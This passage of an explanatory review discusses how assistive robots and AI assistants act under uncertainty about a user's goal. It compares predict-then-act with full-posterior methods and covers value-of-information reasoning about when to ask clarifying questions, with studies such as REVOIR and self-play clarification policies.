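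The comparison with predict-then-act does not isolate the effect of using a single estimate instead of a full posterior. Predict-then-act measured confidence by the distance from the hand to the nearest target, not by the posterior probability of a goal, so it could not help until the hand was close. A robot that acted on the MAP goal from the start might have turned the fork just as early, since every bite required the same turn. The study shows that waiting for confidence can hurt performance, but not how much of the benefit came from averaging over goals.

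In a third study, a person and a robot wrapped gifts together. The person tied a ribbon around each of four boxes and the robot stamped them, but they could not work on the same box at once. With the predict-then-act method, the robot waited until one goal reached 50% confidence, chose a different box and stopped watching the person. With the full-distribution method, it kept updating its estimate and changed course when necessary. Javdani and colleagues also included a robot that stamped the boxes in a fixed order, and they reported results for 26 people.

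| | Fixed order | Predict-then-act | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's task time | 46.4 s | 56.7 s | 64.6 s |
| Total time | 58.6 s | 60.6 s | 65.9 s |
| Trials with a collision | 12 of 26 | 8 of 26 | 0 of 26 |

The full-distribution method avoided collisions but was the slowest, partly because predict-then-act could use a faster motion planner once it had chosen a box. People waited 0.5 seconds for the robot, compared with 1.6 seconds with the fixed order. Their ratings depended on whether there had been a collision, and the method made no further difference.

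### When a question is worth asking

A robot that can talk can also ask which folder its colleague wants. A reliable answer would let the robot get 1 instead of the 0.5 it gets from carrying both, so the question is worth asking if the burden on the colleague is less than 0.5. If the answer is right only 90% of the time, the robot expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 from following it, and the question is worth only 0.2. Asking is more valuable when the robot has no good hedge. If it could carry just one folder, a reliable answer would raise its expected value from −0.2 to 1, a gain of 1.2.

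*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) also starts from the improvement an answer allows when deciding what to ask. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses expected regret, the average shortfall from the best action for the person's real goal. For the robot carrying both folders, expected regret is 0.5, which equals the value of a reliable answer. A robot that has kept only the MAP estimate "blue" can't make either calculation because it no longer has the probability of "red".

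*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces an assistant called REVOIR that makes this comparison before each response. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and weights each one. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, works out how well it could act after each answer, and asks only if the expected gain outweighs the downside of asking.

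This differs from asking until the assistant is sure. A question can reveal a lot about the user without changing what the assistant should do, and one response from the assistant may serve several possible intentions. In tests on ambiguous factual questions, methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty came close to REVOIR in accuracy, but with GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

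Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR on cooking tasks for users with hidden preferences, such as a preference for non-dairy milk. For users it had not seen before, REVOIR satisfied 49.5% of preferences, about the same as an assistant that always asked, but it asked roughly one-eleventh as many questions. The figure rose to 56.0% when REVOIR was also given examples of other users' preferences. These examples work much like a prior taken from other users, and here they helped more than the extra questions did.

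Questions are also less valuable when the user can easily correct a mistake. When the simulated users could reject a wrong answer and explain the problem, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the other methods needed more.

*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds hedging, in which an assistant answers more than one interpretation of a question. If a user asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, the assistant can guess that they mean the men's team, give the figures for both the men's and women's teams, or ask which team they mean. The best choice depends on the penalty for asking a question and the penalty for each extra word, since a long answer is a nuisance to someone listening in a car.

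They stated both penalties in the prompt and trained Gemma 2, a nine-billion-parameter model, to maximise accuracy minus the penalties. The trained model asked a question in 55% of conversations when there was no penalty for asking and in 18% when the penalty was 20 points out of 100 per question. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received only instructions, asked more often as the penalty rose, from 24% to 50%. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often as the penalty rose, but it gave several answers too often. Both Gemini models were more accurate on ambiguous questions than the trained model but scored lower once the penalties were included, so knowing more facts did not make them better at choosing whether to guess, hedge or ask.

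Newer models also have trouble deciding when to ask. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models followed instructions about which piece to place. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked for clarification too rarely to show that they asked at the right moments. The models held back or asked more often when their stated beliefs were spread over more pieces, but this spread predicted their mistakes poorly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning models asked very few questions at higher reasoning effort. An assistant with a poorly calibrated posterior will misjudge the value of a question even if it calculates the rest correctly.

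*Vision* (2026) proposes that, besides acting, hedging or asking, assistants could make a suggestion, keep watching, or choose an action that the user can undo. A home assistant might adjust the lights by itself in a situation it has seen many times, but only suggest the change in a new one. If the email assistant moved a newsletter to a folder for a month before deleting it, a mistake would do much less harm, so the assistant could act on a less certain estimate.

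Most of this evidence comes from simulated users. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had people check their simulator, and these people agreed with it on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, but the team did not test REVOIR with real users. The researchers also chose the numerical penalties for asking questions. In the grasping study, people leaned towards the slower method that left them feeling more in control, and a penalty based only on the number of questions and words would not account for that feeling.
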